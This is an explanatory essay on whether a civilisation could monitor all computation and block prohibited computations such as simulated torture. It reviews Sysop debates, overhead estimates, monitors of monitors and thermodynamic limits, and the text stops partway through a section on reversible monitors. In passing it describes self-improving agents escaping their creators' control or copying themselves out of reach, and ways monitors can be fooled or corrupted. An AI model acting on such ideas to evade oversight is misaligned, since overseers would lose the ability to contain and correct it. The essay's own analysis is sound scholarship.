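# Could a civilisation monitor all its computation and prevent particular computations from running?

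## What it would mean to monitor all computation

Monitoring all computation would mean observing every computer in some region, perhaps a planet or a galaxy, to find prohibited computations. A prohibited computation is one that a rule forbids no matter who owns the computer. A monitor is any system that observes computations to find prohibited ones. Most people who discuss the idea picture a civilisation far more advanced than today's, able to simulate entire minds, and they want such a rule because a simulated mind might suffer.

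In March 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of nanotechnology, life extension and machine intelligence, argued over whether a civilisation could monitor and restrict its computation. The thread followed the economist Robin Hanson's (2001) *How To Live In A Simulation*, which offered advice to people who suspect that their world is someone else's simulation. On 14 March Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicted in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* that future "Sysop Citizenship Rules" would forbid anyone to simulate even one person without consent. The next day, in a reply with the same title, Robert Bradbury (2001) asked how anyone could know what other people do with their computronium (matter engineered for computing), or enforce a rule about it. He imagined travelling to a nearby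 brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, and turning it into simulations full of carnage, suffering and death. He asked what harm this would do, since it would all be virtual.

Both the question and the brown dwarf therefore come from Bradbury. Gordon Worley (2001) quoted the question that afternoon in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, beneath a line that credited only Yudkowsky.

Bradbury thought that nobody could enforce such a rule. He compared it with a ban on some kinds of nanotechnology, which would be unenforceable because an inspector would have to take an object apart atom by atom to be sure that it contained no illegal device. Rules would have to be voluntary, and he thought that everyone would accept the same ones only if they all shared the same data and experiences, and so lost their individuality. The comparison doesn't cover Yudkowsky's proposal, which was to have monitoring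 in place before others built anything. Inspectors need to dismantle an object only if someone else built it before they arrived.

Computation is a physical process. A computer is matter whose states stand for something and whose changes follow a rule. Even billiard balls can compute if a ball on a track stands for 1 and an empty track for 0, with collisions where the tracks cross carrying out logic. Every program needs some matter, energy and time, so it always runs somewhere. Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) says that a mechanical nanocomputer that uses hundreds or thousands of atoms for each element is probably too primitive to count, and that a better example would be a lattice in which every atom does computational work.

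The Sysop, in the same work, is a superintelligent AI that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People would own their computronium but control it through the Sysop. When Bradbury asked whether anyone could hold such power, Yudkowsky replied that an attempt to violate someone's rights would produce an error. Worley's objection was about who should hold it. He said that his own machines would be building his own computronium, and that he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage.

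### Reasons for prohibiting a computation

The main reason discussed in the thread was suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), also in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, replied to Bradbury that a simulation is a physical event like any other, and that if the beings in it are conscious, their well-being matters as much as that of people with biological brains. He accepted the awkward consequence for privacy, that a mind powerful enough to create a person by imagining them in detail would not be free to imagine whatever it liked, just as parents are not free to maltreat a child.

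In another message of 15 March, Bradbury offered a second defence. He argued that pain is an interpretation that people can learn to refuse, as sword swallowers do, and that simulated people need the chance to suffer to discover that they have this choice. This defence assumes that simulated people have experiences and make choices, although Bradbury had dismissed them as not real in the brown dwarf passage. It works only for someone who thinks that the lesson is worth the pain and that the creator may decide this for the simulated people. Bradbury did think that creators had wide rights. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted the next day, he held that they were entitled to shut down a simulated universe once it stopped being useful.

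Such beings could exist without anyone intending cruelty. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky considered an AI that tries to predict the people around it. The most accurate model of a person may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person too. An AI that tests and discards a trillion such models to improve its predictions may have killed a trillion people.

*Computation Hazards* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended this worry to a general category of large harms that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation. It described two ways this could happen. A program could try so many algorithms by brute force that some of them happen to be minds, or it could model minds because its task calls for it, such as predicting what a certain engineer would do if offered a contract. A commenter objected to the first route, doubting that even a galaxy of computronium could try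 10^1000 possibilities, and the post's author agreed that running most algorithms was unrealistic and mainly of philosophical interest. The objection does not apply to the second route. This is useful for a monitor because accidental minds should then turn up mostly in programs that deal with people.

Another commenter doubted that simulating a suffering person creates any suffering. The commenter's argument is that if every possible world already exists, the simulation only shows suffering that exists anyway, and declining to run it helps nobody. Anyone who accepts that premise loses this reason for prohibition, but few people have grounds to accept it, and on Bostrom's view the suffering happens in the computer running the simulation.

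Dangerous optimising programs are a different reason to monitor computation. *Computation Hazards* covers agents, which are programs that choose actions for their consequences, and especially agents that can improve themselves. Such a program might seek more hardware and energy and try to escape the control of whoever started it. It could also arise inside another program, since a system that predicts the world may have to simulate the powerful agents in it. A critic in the comments replied that this danger has little in common with simulated suffering. That is true for enforcement, because a dangerous agent does its damage by affecting something outside the computer, so guards on the computer's outputs may contain it, while suffering can occur in a computer that has no outputs.

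The remaining reason concerns preparations for attack. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in independent communities, and asked why these communities should stay at peace. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor can eventually take over every community without strong enough protection. But a ruling class can torture trillions of people without outsiders being able to stop it if defence is easier. He concluded that a friendly superintelligence would probably choose to become a Sysop, though he said new facts could overturn this prediction.

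The research group Forethought has since proposed a narrower institution in *A nightwatchman on every probe*. A superintelligence called a nightwatchman, placed in every settled star system, would enforce only prohibitions on seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. The most extreme worry among these is that someone might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. Jeff Bone's *Re: Sysop yet again* (2001) listed an accident of this kind among the risks a Sysop would face, though he called most of his list probably pure fantasy. Computation would be only a step towards triggering vacuum decay, so a monitor that missed the design work might still catch the construction of the apparatus.

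### Four tasks

Bradbury's question about how to "know or enforce" covers four separate tasks, and succeeding at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

A monitor must find every computer. Yudkowsky assumed this would already be done. When Justin Corwin asked why he could not leave the Sysop's territory, Yudkowsky replied that a starship needs matter, that all the matter in the Solar System would already be "SysopMatter", and that anything the traveller built at Alpha Centauri would be SysopMatter too. His answer works if the Sysop reaches all the matter before anyone else can hide some of it. It does not cover a ship that left earlier or another civilisation.

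The monitor must also know what each computer is running. A complete register of data centres would not show this, and encryption can hide a program's content even from someone with full access to the machine. Inspecting a program closely can also be dangerous. *Computation Hazards* points out that a test for whether an algorithm is a person might create one, either by running parts of the algorithm or by modelling a person for comparison. A monitor that checked for simulated torture by running the computation again would repeat the torture.

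Whoever monitors a computation must then judge whether it is prohibited. When Dave Sill asked Yudkowsky how to detect consciousness, Yudkowsky answered that he did not know and would settle for whatever a friendly AI came up with. Corwin's case shows how fine the line may be. He wanted to simulate minds of roughly human level to investigate a small point in game theory. Most of them would be hurt, and all would die when he reclaimed the hardware. Yudkowsky told him to run the experiment in less detail, so that no person formed. The same experiment could thus be harmless or monstrous depending on its level of detail, and somebody has to determine where the change occurs. Bradbury foresaw that programmers would build things that look and talk like conscious beings but fall just outside the legal definition. Yudkowsky replied that this was as it should be. He is right if the definition matches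 the facts about consciousness, but if it is too narrow, programmers will create conscious victims whom the law does not recognise.

Finally, the monitor must stop the computation in time, and the deadline depends on why the computation is prohibited. Stopping a cruel simulation halfway still spares its inhabitants the second half, but stopping a self-improving agent may achieve nothing if it has already copied itself elsewhere. Distance makes stopping in time harder. The nearest known brown dwarfs are about six and a half light-years away, so observers on Earth would learn of Bradbury's project six and a half years after it began, and their order to stop would take another six and a half years to arrive. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to act before the violation, because punishment afterwards is not an option.

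### Impossible, expensive or merely imperfect

People who say that nobody could do all this may mean that no amount of resources would suffice, or only that the drawbacks would be too great. LessWrong's page on nonperson predicates makes the first kind of claim. It concludes that perfectly separating people from non-people is impossible because of the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Bradbury's atom-by-atom inspection is an example of the second kind, since it is physically possible but would destroy whatever was inspected.

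Better technology can reduce the resources that monitoring needs, but it cannot remove a limit set by a theorem. A theorem of this kind usually rules out less than it seems to, because it applies only to tests that are right about every possible program. The same page also describes practical tests that clear most harmless programs quickly and leave the doubtful ones for closer study. A civilisation could use such tests if it were willing to forbid some harmless programs by mistake.

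People also disagree about how much success would be enough. In December 2001 Brian Atkins, defending the Singularity Institute's plans in an exchange that Bone quoted, said that preventing 99.999% of bad things was a worthy goal and that even 10% would be worthwhile. Bone agreed with the goal but doubted that the path was practical and warned of a trade-off between safety and liberty. Forethought wants 100% reliability in every inhabited star system. It grants that nobody can achieve this today and looks to backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification.

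Each standard makes sense for a different kind of prohibition. Suppose that a monitor stops 99.999% of attempts and that 100,000 groups each make one independent attempt. If they are trying to run simulations of torture, about one will succeed, and the monitor will have prevented nearly all of the suffering. If they are trying to destroy the universe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Yudkowsky made the same point by saying that anyone who flips through a deck of cards for long enough will turn up the ace of spades. An argument that perfect monitoring would take too many resources is therefore a strong reason not to rely on monitoring to prevent universal destruction, but a much weaker reason not to use it to reduce cruelty.

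Three quantities describe the resources that monitoring requires. Coverage, s, is the share of all computation that a monitor examines. The examination ratio, r, is the resources needed to examine a computation divided by the resources needed to run it. Replaying a computation has a ratio of about one, while glancing at a program's label has a ratio close to zero. Overhead, c, is the resources used for monitoring divided by the resources used to run all computation, and it equals coverage multiplied by the examination ratio, or c = sr.

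A monitor can cover only the computers it has found. Examination effort is the work of reading a program and judging it. Neither coverage nor examination effort includes the force needed to stop an owner who refuses to comply, which could be large. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Jim Fehlinger argued that a Sysop would have to out-think any alliance of its own clients, and so would have to keep growing for as long as they did.

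## The argument that monitoring would consume most available resources

A Sysop that has to grow whenever its clients do could use most of the resources that its clients wanted for themselves. Eugen Leitl raised this worry on the Extropians list in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), six months before Bradbury imagined his brown dwarf. He asked how many operations the Sysop would need to sample every course that a whole society's behaviour could take, because he wanted to know how large it would be and how much it would leave for everyone else. He gave no figure, and neither did Yudkowsky, who answered the same day that he had proposed nothing of the kind, because the Sysop would protect individual rights and would not search for the best of all possible worlds.

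### The estimates of Sandberg, Leitl and Goetz

In August 2001 Brian Atkins asked what stable future there could be other than a Sysop or total death. Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, replied that a Sysop would fail for the same reason as an enlightened despot, a ruler with absolute power who tries to use it for everyone's good. Such a ruler needs accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human can have. An AI ruler would have to handle information on the same order of magnitude as all the information processing in society. It would therefore be a sizeable part of society, and would have to analyse its own activity too. Whenever another system became more complex, the ruler would have to do the same to keep ahead. Sandberg concluded that either growth must stop or society would become part of an ever more complex system that spends most of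 its resources monitoring itself.

One weakness in Sandberg's argument is that a record of what people want is far smaller than a record of everything they compute. A shop, for example, can learn what its customers like without following their every thought. This weakness mostly disappears when the monitor is looking for simulated suffering, because the suffering happens in the computation itself. The argument is therefore stronger against monitoring for prohibited computations than against monitoring by the despots Sandberg had in mind.

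In *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (May 2002), Leitl wrote that he did not see how the Sysop, which he called the "despot", could consume considerably less than 90% of all available resources. He thought it would also slow down the fastest processes, but did not say by how much. Wei Dai, another member of the list, had suggested discussing how a Sysop should divide resources among its users, and Leitl had recommended a back-of-the-envelope calculation of what the Sysop itself would need. Yudkowsky told him to show the numbers, and Leitl posted his estimate two days later.

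In a LessWrong comment beneath a follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay *Nonsentient Optimizers* (27 December 2008), Philip Goetz gave two estimates of how much of the accessible universe's computronium a Sysop would use. He was worried about waste because he counted sentience among the basic goods, and computronium in a nonsentient Sysop would contribute nothing to that good. He supposed that the sizes of intelligences follow a power law, in which a few are enormous and most are small, and that the Sysop is the largest. It would then use around 20% to 50% of the computronium. But to stay in charge, the Sysop would probably destroy any AI that reached the second tier, which would raise its share to about 70% to 90%.

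Goetz showed no calculation, but a simple one gives figures in his lower range. Suppose that the second-largest mind is half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third, and so on. The largest then has 48% of the total if there are four minds, 20% if there are 83, and only 7% if there are a million. If size falls more steeply, in inverse proportion to rank to the power of 1.5, the largest mind has at least 38% however many others there are.

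A mind would have to destroy many others to reach 70%. In a society of 100 minds that follows the gentler law, the largest starts with 19%. If it destroys the next nine and takes everything they had, it reaches 56%, and it must absorb eleven more to pass 70%. A more basic difficulty is that Goetz was estimating how much a dominant mind would end up with, which may be far more than monitoring requires. A civilisation that designs its Sysop can choose its size. A Sysop that owned half the universe's computronium might also use most of it for something other than watching people.

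### How overhead becomes a share of all resources

Suppose that a civilisation uses an amount U of resources for ordinary computation. With an overhead of c, the monitor uses a further cU, so the total is U(1 + c). The monitor's share of the total is

c / (1 + c)

and the share left for everything else is 1 / (1 + c). Since c = sr, the monitor's share depends only on how much it examines and how closely. The figures in the table are illustrations and not measurements of any real system.

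| Coverage (s) | Examination ratio (r) | Overhead (c) | Monitor's share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 0.01% |

Leitl's 90% corresponds to an overhead of 9, meaning the monitor does nine units of work for every unit it watches. Goetz's lower range corresponds to an overhead of 0.25 to 1, and his higher range to about 2.3 to 9. Sandberg's "same order of magnitude" is much vaguer. If it means within a factor of ten either way, the monitor could take from 9% to 91% of the total.

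A more extreme version of the argument holds that even a very bad monitor could consume much of the matter in the universe. This is a reconstruction, not a claim made by Sandberg, Leitl or Goetz, who were all discussing a ruler that does its job well. The fourth row of the table shows how it could be true. If a monitor examines 1% of computations and uses a hundred times the resources on each that its owner used to run it, monitoring takes half of all resources and still misses 99% of computations. A ratio of 100 is not absurd on Leitl's premises, since a warden would reach it by running a hundred possible continuations of each computation in full detail.

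The last row has the same coverage and takes about a ten-thousandth of all resources. A monitor with poor coverage therefore uses a large share of resources only if it examines the few things it covers extremely thoroughly. Defending the extreme version requires showing that less intensive examinations are worthless, so that a civilisation must either use a hundred times the original computation or learn nothing. This is hard to defend as a general rule, because cryptographers and complexity theorists have found ways to check some computations with much less computation than it took to run them.

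Monitoring even a small share of computations may also deter people from running cruel simulations. Suppose that a monitor examines 1% of computations at random and confiscates the computers of anyone it finds running such a simulation. Someone who runs them one after another has about an even chance of losing the hardware by the 69th. That risk would seriously deter a person who wants to do this for centuries, but it wouldn't protect the victims of simulations that finished before the monitor caught one.

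*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that fully preventing such torture seems to require intensive monitoring, and asks how that could work in detail. It does not estimate the overhead, but it asks how much computing hardware private owners will have and how many digital minds that hardware could run. The answers would help determine how much hardware must be monitored. A monitor could ignore computers too small to run a mind, provided that owners could not secretly link them together.

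### Testing Leitl's premises

Leitl called his figure off-the-cuff and did not calculate it. He based it on five premises: a mature civilisation has no spare resources, each agent needs its own warden, the warden must be smarter than the agent, the warden must simulate the consequences of the agent's actions, and the wardens must keep one another up to date.

He first argued that mature civilisations use every atom and every joule, so anything a monitor consumes leaves less for everyone else. In a paper on planet-sized computers, Sandberg described how a civilisation might reach this point, as its parts compete for limited resources and grow until they fill the available niche. Even Yudkowsky, in a message that Samantha Atkins quoted in September 2000, found it easily conceivable that the Solar System's resources would be gone within hours, because people might run a million or a billion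 times faster than now and some would still want to reproduce.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2002 reply to Leitl that the rush for resources was avoidable. It makes sense to grab resources quickly if somebody else will consume whatever you leave, but not if you own them securely, and the Sysop would protect ownership. This is a good answer to the problem of a race between owners, but it doesn't cover an owner who fills their own share with copies of themselves.

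Scarcity doesn't change the ratio c, but it determines whether the monitor displaces something valuable or runs on matter that would otherwise be idle. A fair comparison should also count the resources people would use to defend themselves without a monitor. Yudkowsky said that under Leitl's alternative everyone would have to stay in defence mode every minute of the day. If defence would otherwise take 30% of everyone's resources, a Sysop that took 20% and made defence unnecessary would leave people with more. A Sysop that took 90% would do so only if defence would otherwise take more than 90%.

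Leitl wanted each agent to have its own warden because he expected events to happen about a million times faster than they do now, so that decisions would have to be made on the spot. Yudkowsky replied that if everyone and everything speeds up together, the comparison with the present is irrelevant. That is true of thinking, but signals would still be limited by the speed of light. If the warden were 300 kilometres away, a report and the order in reply would take two thousandths of a second, which would feel like half an hour to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

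Wardens therefore have to be close to the agents they watch, but one warden could serve everybody within a few hundred metres. The number of wardens matters much less than the resources each uses relative to its agent. A trillion wardens, each using a thousandth as much as its agent, have an overhead of 0.001. For monitoring to consume 90% of all resources with one warden per agent, each warden must use nine times as much as the agent it watches.

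Leitl also thought that slowing agents down to gain time for decisions would be inconsistent and carry its own penalties. This problem is separate from the overhead. If a warden examines each step before the next one begins, and the examination takes as long as the step, the agent runs at half speed even if the warden's hardware costs nothing.

Leitl argues that the wardens must be large because each has to be considerably smarter than the smartest agents around, or an agent will outsmart it. Atkins had answered a similar point in his reply to Sandberg the previous August. He said that the Sysop would have to match the intelligence of the most complex entity in its territory, but not the capacity of the whole society. It would need to evaluate each new thing it met, but would then have the "recipe" stored. As civilisation spread, it could place copies of itself in new locations. Atkins expected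 the underlying cost to be fairly stable, like that of electricity or government today.

In a society of a million minds of equal size, a single warden of that size would add only a millionth to the resources in use, but it could give each mind only a millionth of its attention. If it made a copy of itself for every mind, the wardens would use as many resources as the minds they monitor, or half the total. Atkins saw that the answer might depend on granularity, by which he meant how copies of the Sysop would be distributed. His reply removes Sandberg's runaway growth in complexity, but it doesn't settle how many copies there would be, which determines most of the overhead.

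Yudkowsky conceded more than Atkins. He pictured the Sysop as the largest mind in the civilisation by several orders of magnitude. In the same society of a million, a Sysop a thousand times larger than anyone else would use only 0.1% of all resources, but with just ten other minds of equal size, it would use 99%. A Sysop can therefore be far larger than any client and still use a small share of resources, as long as no client is very large. Fehlinger wanted it to out-think any alliance of clients, which is much harder. If intelligence added up, a Sysop that could match everyone together would need half of all resources. But allies have to coordinate and trust each other, so a single large mind could probably match them with less.

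Stored verdicts help most where many people run the same programs. If 99% of computations repeat something the Sysop has already judged, and looking up an old verdict takes almost no resources, the average examination ratio falls to about a hundredth of the ratio for new computations. This would work well for standard software but poorly for minds, which change as they learn. Anyone who wanted to avoid a stored verdict could also alter a program slightly. Atkins also said that the Sysop could simulate an unfamiliar thing to find out what it does, but this saves no resources.

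Some kinds of enforcement don't require an intelligent monitor. An ordinary processor doesn't have to be more intelligent than a program to stop it from writing to memory reserved for another program. Recognising a disguised simulation of torture is harder, because its owner can try one disguise after another until the monitor fails to detect one.

Leitl's estimate is high mainly because he assumed that the warden must simulate consequences. An action may do its harm a second, a minute or a year later, and nobody can undo it, so he thought that each warden would need a model of the entire world in which to sample what might follow. He distinguished "hard bounds", which stop an agent from doing something it tries to do, from "soft bounds", under which the despot steers the agent's development so that it never wants to try. Soft bounds would take far more computation, because the warden has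 to compare several possible futures of the agent before choosing a correction.

Yudkowsky called soft bounds evil and grossly unnecessary, and said he would consider them a reason to abandon the whole scenario. He also denied that hard bounds require much prediction. He argued that an action that violates somebody's will should be easy to detect, because it requires manipulating that person's property. If someone wants to do something so subtle that the Sysop can't tell whether it is good or bad for them, he considered that their own responsibility.

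Taken literally, Leitl's premise gives a figure far above 90%. If a billion wardens each ran a full model of the world, the models would need a billion times as much computation as the world itself. For the wardens to take only 90%, each model must use about 1/110,000,000 of the world's computation. Leitl gave no reason for choosing this level of detail. If each model used a thousandth of that amount, the wardens' share would be below 1%.

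Atkins and Bone debated a related question in December 2001. In a passage that Bone quoted, Atkins suggested that a superintelligence could predict earthquakes by simulating the whole planet, and that a very small chunk of the Earth might provide enough hardware. Bone replied that warning people in time would require fine-grained simulation of a wide range of dangers, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. Atkins may be right if a coarse model of the planet is enough to predict an earthquake. But Leitl was describing a civilisation that has already put all its matter to use, and a small piece of computronium cannot in general simulate a whole planet of equally good computronium step by step at the same speed.

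Prohibited simulations change this part of the dispute, because the harm is in the computation itself. A monitor does not have to forecast what will follow from a simulation of torture, so the most resource-intensive requirement in Leitl's argument no longer applies. Yudkowsky's test, which takes few resources, also fails here. Bradbury would be using only his own matter on his brown dwarf, so a Sysop that guarded only the borders between owners would let him carry on. The Sysop would have to examine what his computers were running to learn that they contained anyone with rights to protect.

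Leitl's remaining premise concerned communication. Wardens that are light-minutes or light-hours apart cannot share a single up-to-date picture of events, and he expected that keeping them even roughly in step would take up a considerable fraction of all traffic. Yudkowsky answered Leitl's message almost line by line but did not address this point. In 2000 he had said that he no more expected distant parts of the Sysop to have conflicting motives than he expected them to arrive at different laws of arithmetic. That addresses the worry that wardens would enforce different rules, but not how a warden would find out what an agent did somewhere else.

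The amount of traffic depends on what the wardens have to share. A verdict on a computation could fit into a few dozen bytes, however long the computation was. If each warden needed a full record of everything in the others' territories, the traffic could exceed all of the society's own. The local warden is enough to deal with a cruel simulation on a single computer. If an owner split the simulation among distant computers so that no part looked suspicious, the wardens would have to share what they had observed. But the parts of the simulation would also have to exchange messages, so the delays that hamper the wardens would slow the simulation too.

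### Monitors that must be monitored

Sandberg remarks that the Sysop's own activity would need analysis, which would add to the work of monitoring. A monitor is also a computer, so it might accidentally create a mind while modelling the people it watches, or somebody might corrupt it and use it to hide prohibited computations.

Suppose that a second layer of monitors watches the first with the same overhead, a third watches the second, and so on. The total resources in use are then

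U(1 + c + c² + c³ + …)

which equals U / (1 − c) if c is less than 1. The share left for ordinary computation is therefore 1 − c. The formula is the same if the monitors watch one another instead of forming layers. In that case the total amount of monitoring, M, must equal c(U + M), which again leaves a share of 1 − c for everything else.

When the overhead c is 0.01, about 99% of resources remain useful whether or not the monitors are themselves monitored. When c is 0.5, monitoring the monitors reduces the useful share from 67% to 50%, and when c is 0.9, it reduces the share from 53% to 10%. Once c reaches 1, each layer of monitoring is at least as large as the one below it, so no finite amount of matter is enough for all the layers, and nothing is left for other uses.

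This makes Sandberg's estimate less certain than his conclusion. Monitors watching other monitors use a share c² of a civilisation's resources, which is more than half only when c is above about 0.71. An overhead of c = 0.3 is arguably still of the same order of magnitude as society's own computation, but it would leave 70% of resources for ordinary use, and only 9% would go to monitors watching monitors.

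The formula also assumes that a monitor is as hard to check as what it watches. If all the monitors are copies of one program, people can study the program once and then check only that nobody has altered the copies. The overhead of watching monitors, d, may therefore be much lower than the overhead of watching everything else, c. The useful share is then (1 − d) / (1 − d + c). With a c of 1 and a d of 0.01, it is 49.7%, compared with 50% if nobody watches the monitors and zero if d is also 1.

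Identical wardens share the same weaknesses, however, so a trick that fools one fools them all. Sandberg worried about threats the Sysop would encounter during its search, and with identical wardens, one successful attack could disable every warden the attacker could reach. Checking that the copies are unaltered would not reveal the flaw, because it would also be in the original. It also would not reveal that a warden had accidentally created a mind, since that depends on what the warden has examined as well as on its program.

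### Whether losing 90% would matter

Yudkowsky also argued that the overhead would be tolerable even if Leitl's estimate were correct. He supposed that the Solar System contains about 10^33 grams of matter and enough computing elements to give citizens 10^52 bytes. A Sysop that took 90% would leave them 10^51 bytes. He thought this would be "subjectively more like 2% overhead than 90% overhead", especially if the available resources were expanding.

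He did not say how he arrived at 2%, but 51 is about 2% less than 52. Comparing those numbers makes sense if value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. Many economists treat an individual's income similarly, because an extra thousand pounds means less to a millionaire than to a poor person.

The size of the loss then depends on where the scale begins. Yudkowsky's exponents count from a single byte, which is too little memory to support a person. If the scale starts instead at the smallest amount that can, someone with 10^20 times this minimum who loses 90% goes from 20 to 19, a loss of 5%. Someone with a hundred times the minimum loses half, and someone with ten times the minimum is left with only the minimum. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works for a civilisation of very rich citizens, but it works badly for the one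 that Leitl described if its population has grown until no resources are spare, since most people would then live close to the minimum.

If value is linear in resources, a civilisation that loses 90% of its resources loses 90% of its value. This view is natural if resources matter because they support lives and each additional happy life counts as much as the last, since a tenth of the memory supports a tenth as many people of the same kind. Yudkowsky's word "subjectively" refers to how the loss would seem to the citizens who exist, which leaves out the other nine-tenths, who would never exist. Goetz's complaint about wasted computronium relies on something close to the linear view. Even on that view, the computronium in a Sysop is not entirely wasted if it makes the remaining lives better.

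The logarithmic view is less plausible for suffering than for wealth. A tenfold increase in wealth may add only a little to a citizen's life, but hardly anyone would say that torturing ten times as many people is only a little worse. If the value of comfort grows logarithmically with resources, while the badness of suffering grows in proportion to the number of victims, a rich civilisation could easily justify giving up 90% of its resources to prevent torture.

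On the linear view the decision depends on how much cruelty there would be without a monitor. As an illustration, let p be the share of unmonitored resources that would go to cruel simulations. Let k be the harm done by a unit of resources used cruelly, divided by the good done by a unit used well. An unmonitored civilisation is then worth 1 − p(1 + k), where 1 is the value of using everything well. A civilisation with a perfect monitor is worth 1 / (1 + c). The monitor is worth having if

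p(1 + k) > c / (1 + c).

If cruelty is as bad as ordinary life is good (k = 1), a monitor that takes 90% of resources is worthwhile only if cruelty would occupy more than 45% of an unmonitored civilisation. If cruelty is a hundred times as bad (k = 100), the threshold falls to about 0.9%. With the same k, the threshold for a monitor that takes 1% of resources is about 0.01%.

A monitor that takes half of all resources and prevents only 1% of the cruelty is almost never worth having. By the same calculation, it improves the outcome only if p(1 + k) is above 0.99, which means that the harm in the unmonitored civilisation would nearly equal or exceed the good. Most of the benefit would then come from the monitor occupying matter that others could have used for computation, so leaving half of the civilisation's matter unused would do nearly as well.

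## What physics charges for observing a computation

Leitl, Sandberg and Goetz all guessed at the overhead of monitoring. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for part of that overhead, because a monitor has to record what it observes and eventually clear its memory to make room for more.

### The energy needed to erase a record

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer that discards information must increase disorder somewhere else. Physicists call this Landauer's principle. If the disorder takes the form of heat, erasing one bit releases at least

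kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* traces the principle to the laws of motion, which never merge two different states into one. An erased bit ends up as 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. A real device reaches the minimum only if it erases infinitely slowly. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, a 2025 tutorial by de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, covers laboratory tests of the principle and erasure in a limited time.

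Bennett concludes that a suitable machine could copy a bit and later remove the copy while giving off almost no heat. If x is the bit under observation and y is a blank bit in the monitor's memory, the operation y := y + x copies x into y, and y := y − x removes the copy. Each operation exactly undoes the other, so neither discards information. The subtraction works only while the monitor has access to an x known to be identical to its copy.

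A monitor could therefore observe using almost no energy until its memory was full. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) assumes that a human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, the top of the paper's range of reasonable estimates. Recording one bit per operation would produce 3 × 10^23 bits a year. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* puts the number of atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter at around 10^25, so a kilogram of memory with one bit on every nucleus would take about 30 years to fill.

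Adding fresh memory doesn't avoid the problem. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that setting a new bit to zero also takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. They suggest waiting, because erasure will take less energy as the universe cools. They calculate that a joule could eventually support 10^30 times as much computation as it does now. A monitor might therefore store its records and erase them in a trillion years.

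Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which matter falls short of maximum disorder. Erasing one bit of memory uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. Today's universe has vast amounts of negentropy, and until a civilisation has used up all it can reach, it gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. A lower temperature would also not reduce the monitor's relative overhead if the watched computer's dissipation, the energy it turns into heat, fell in the same proportion.

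Some physicists dispute that copying a bit can dissipate almost no energy. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in the journal *Foundations* whose title attributes the entropy increase to measurement rather than erasure. If that is right, a monitor dissipates energy when it records a bit and cannot avoid this by undoing the record later. Bennett answered earlier objections of this kind by pointing to explicit models, including a clockwork mechanism, that measure reversibly. The dispute hardly matters for a monitor that records a bit and then erases it in the ordinary way, because it produces the heat either way, whether during recording or erasure.

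### Watching a reversible computer

The minimum is negligible compared with the energy ordinary computers already use. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, puts their dissipation at around 10^8 times the Landauer amount. At that rate, a machine performing 10^16 one-bit operations a second would use about 2.9 kilowatts at room temperature, while the minimum for erasing one recorded bit per operation is 29 microwatts. A monitor built from the same components would need far more than the minimum, but the laws of physics would allow a more efficient one.

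The comparison changes for a reversible computer, which never discards information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four inputs, so nobody can work out the input from an output of 0. A reversible gate passes on enough of its input for the step to run backwards. Bennett showed in 1973 that any deterministic computation can run reversibly if the computer keeps the input. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies the answer into a separate register and then retraces its steps, which clears the intermediate results without discarding information. It still has to correct errors and overcome a kind of friction, but the friction per step falls as the computer slows down.

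Suppose that a reversible computer dissipates a thousandth of kT ln 2 per step. A monitor that records one bit per step and later erases it dissipates at least kT ln 2 per step, a thousand times as much as the computation. If it records only 1% of the steps, it still dissipates ten times as much as the computation, which is 91% of the total. Leitl reached a similar figure by imagining wardens that simulate the world, but the figure here doesn't even include analysing the records. To keep its overhead down to 1%, the monitor could record only one step in 100,000.

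The figure of a thousandth is an illustration. Bennett says that almost all data processing in practice uses far more energy than the Landauer minimum, but Lloyd reports that reversible electronic circuits dissipate considerably less than conventional ones. A civilisation short of energy would have a strong reason to build reversible computers, and Leitl was describing a civilisation with nothing to spare. The physical argument against monitoring is therefore strongest for the civilisation he described and very weak for today's data centres.

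### A monitor that undoes its own work

The monitor could be reversible too. It would copy what it observed, work out a verdict, save it, and then run its examination backwards to clear everything else. It would have to erase at most the verdict, which might be a single bit.

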